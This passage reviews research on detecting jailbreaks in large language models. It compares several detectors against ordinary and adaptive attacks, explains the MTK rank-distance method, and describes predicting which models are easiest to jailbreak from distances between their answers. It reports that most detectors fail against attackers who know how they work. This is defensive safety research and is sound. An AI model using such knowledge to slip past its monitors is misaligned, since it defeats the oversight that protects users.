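A signal that detects ordinary jailbreaks may fail against an attacker who knows how the detector uses it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors against both kinds of attack in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. HiddenDetect compares activations with a refusal vector, SaP checks whether an activation lies inside a learned safe region, and HSF trains a small classifier on the last layer. GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on ordinary benign prompts.

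| Detector | Ordinary attack detected, Llama-2-7B | Informed attack detected, Llama-2-7B | Informed attack detected, Vicuna-7B | False alarms on harmless requests that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 9% |
| MTK (Zhang and colleagues) | 95% | 76% | 85% | 2% |

The first four detectors largely failed against informed attackers, much as image detectors based on feature distances had. Good separation on a fixed set of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform once attackers adapt to it.

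Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MTK, compares a new prompt's activations with those of 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the references by distance from the new prompt, nearest first, and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If the three nearest references are harmful and the fourth is benign, for example, the nearest benign reference has rank 4. The detector flags the prompt if its sequence of averages differs too much from those of benign prompts.

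According to Zhang and colleagues, benign prompts stay near other benign prompts in all layers. Jailbreaks tend to lie near harmful requests in the middle layers and move towards benign ones in later layers. This would explain how a prompt can carry signs of harm and still end up in a region where the model complies.

Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker cannot follow their gradient and has to use an approximation. Image defences with unhelpful gradients often looked strong until someone found a better attack. MTK's creators designed the attacks used to test it against informed attackers, so its true detection rate against such attackers could be lower than reported.

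### Predicting susceptibility from distances between models

The position of a whole model, rather than a prompt, might also predict how easily attackers can jailbreak it. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), the distances come from the models' answers, which another network converts into vectors. If $\mu_i$ is the table of average answer vectors that model $i$ gives to $m$ prompts, the distance between two models is

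$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This makes it possible to compare models whose activations are not available.

Helm and colleagues collected answers from 82 models and used 79 of those models for prediction. They repeatedly took 50 models with known attack success rates and tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of the other 29. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for guessing. With 50 prompts per model instead of 2,622, distances alone scored 0.87. Adding each model's attack success rate on the same 50 prompts raised the score to 0.94.

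Most of that prediction came from direct testing, which received an average weight of 84%. The distances were more useful when there were only a few prompts, and with a single prompt, direct testing received a weight of 17%. Even harmless prompts gave useful distances, so models that answer ordinary questions alike also tend to be similarly easy to jailbreak.

Helm and colleagues also used the distances to choose defences. They optimised defences on a few models and gave every other model the defence from its nearest neighbour. This worked 4.1% better than using a defence from the same provider, and three well-chosen models were enough to cover the whole collection.
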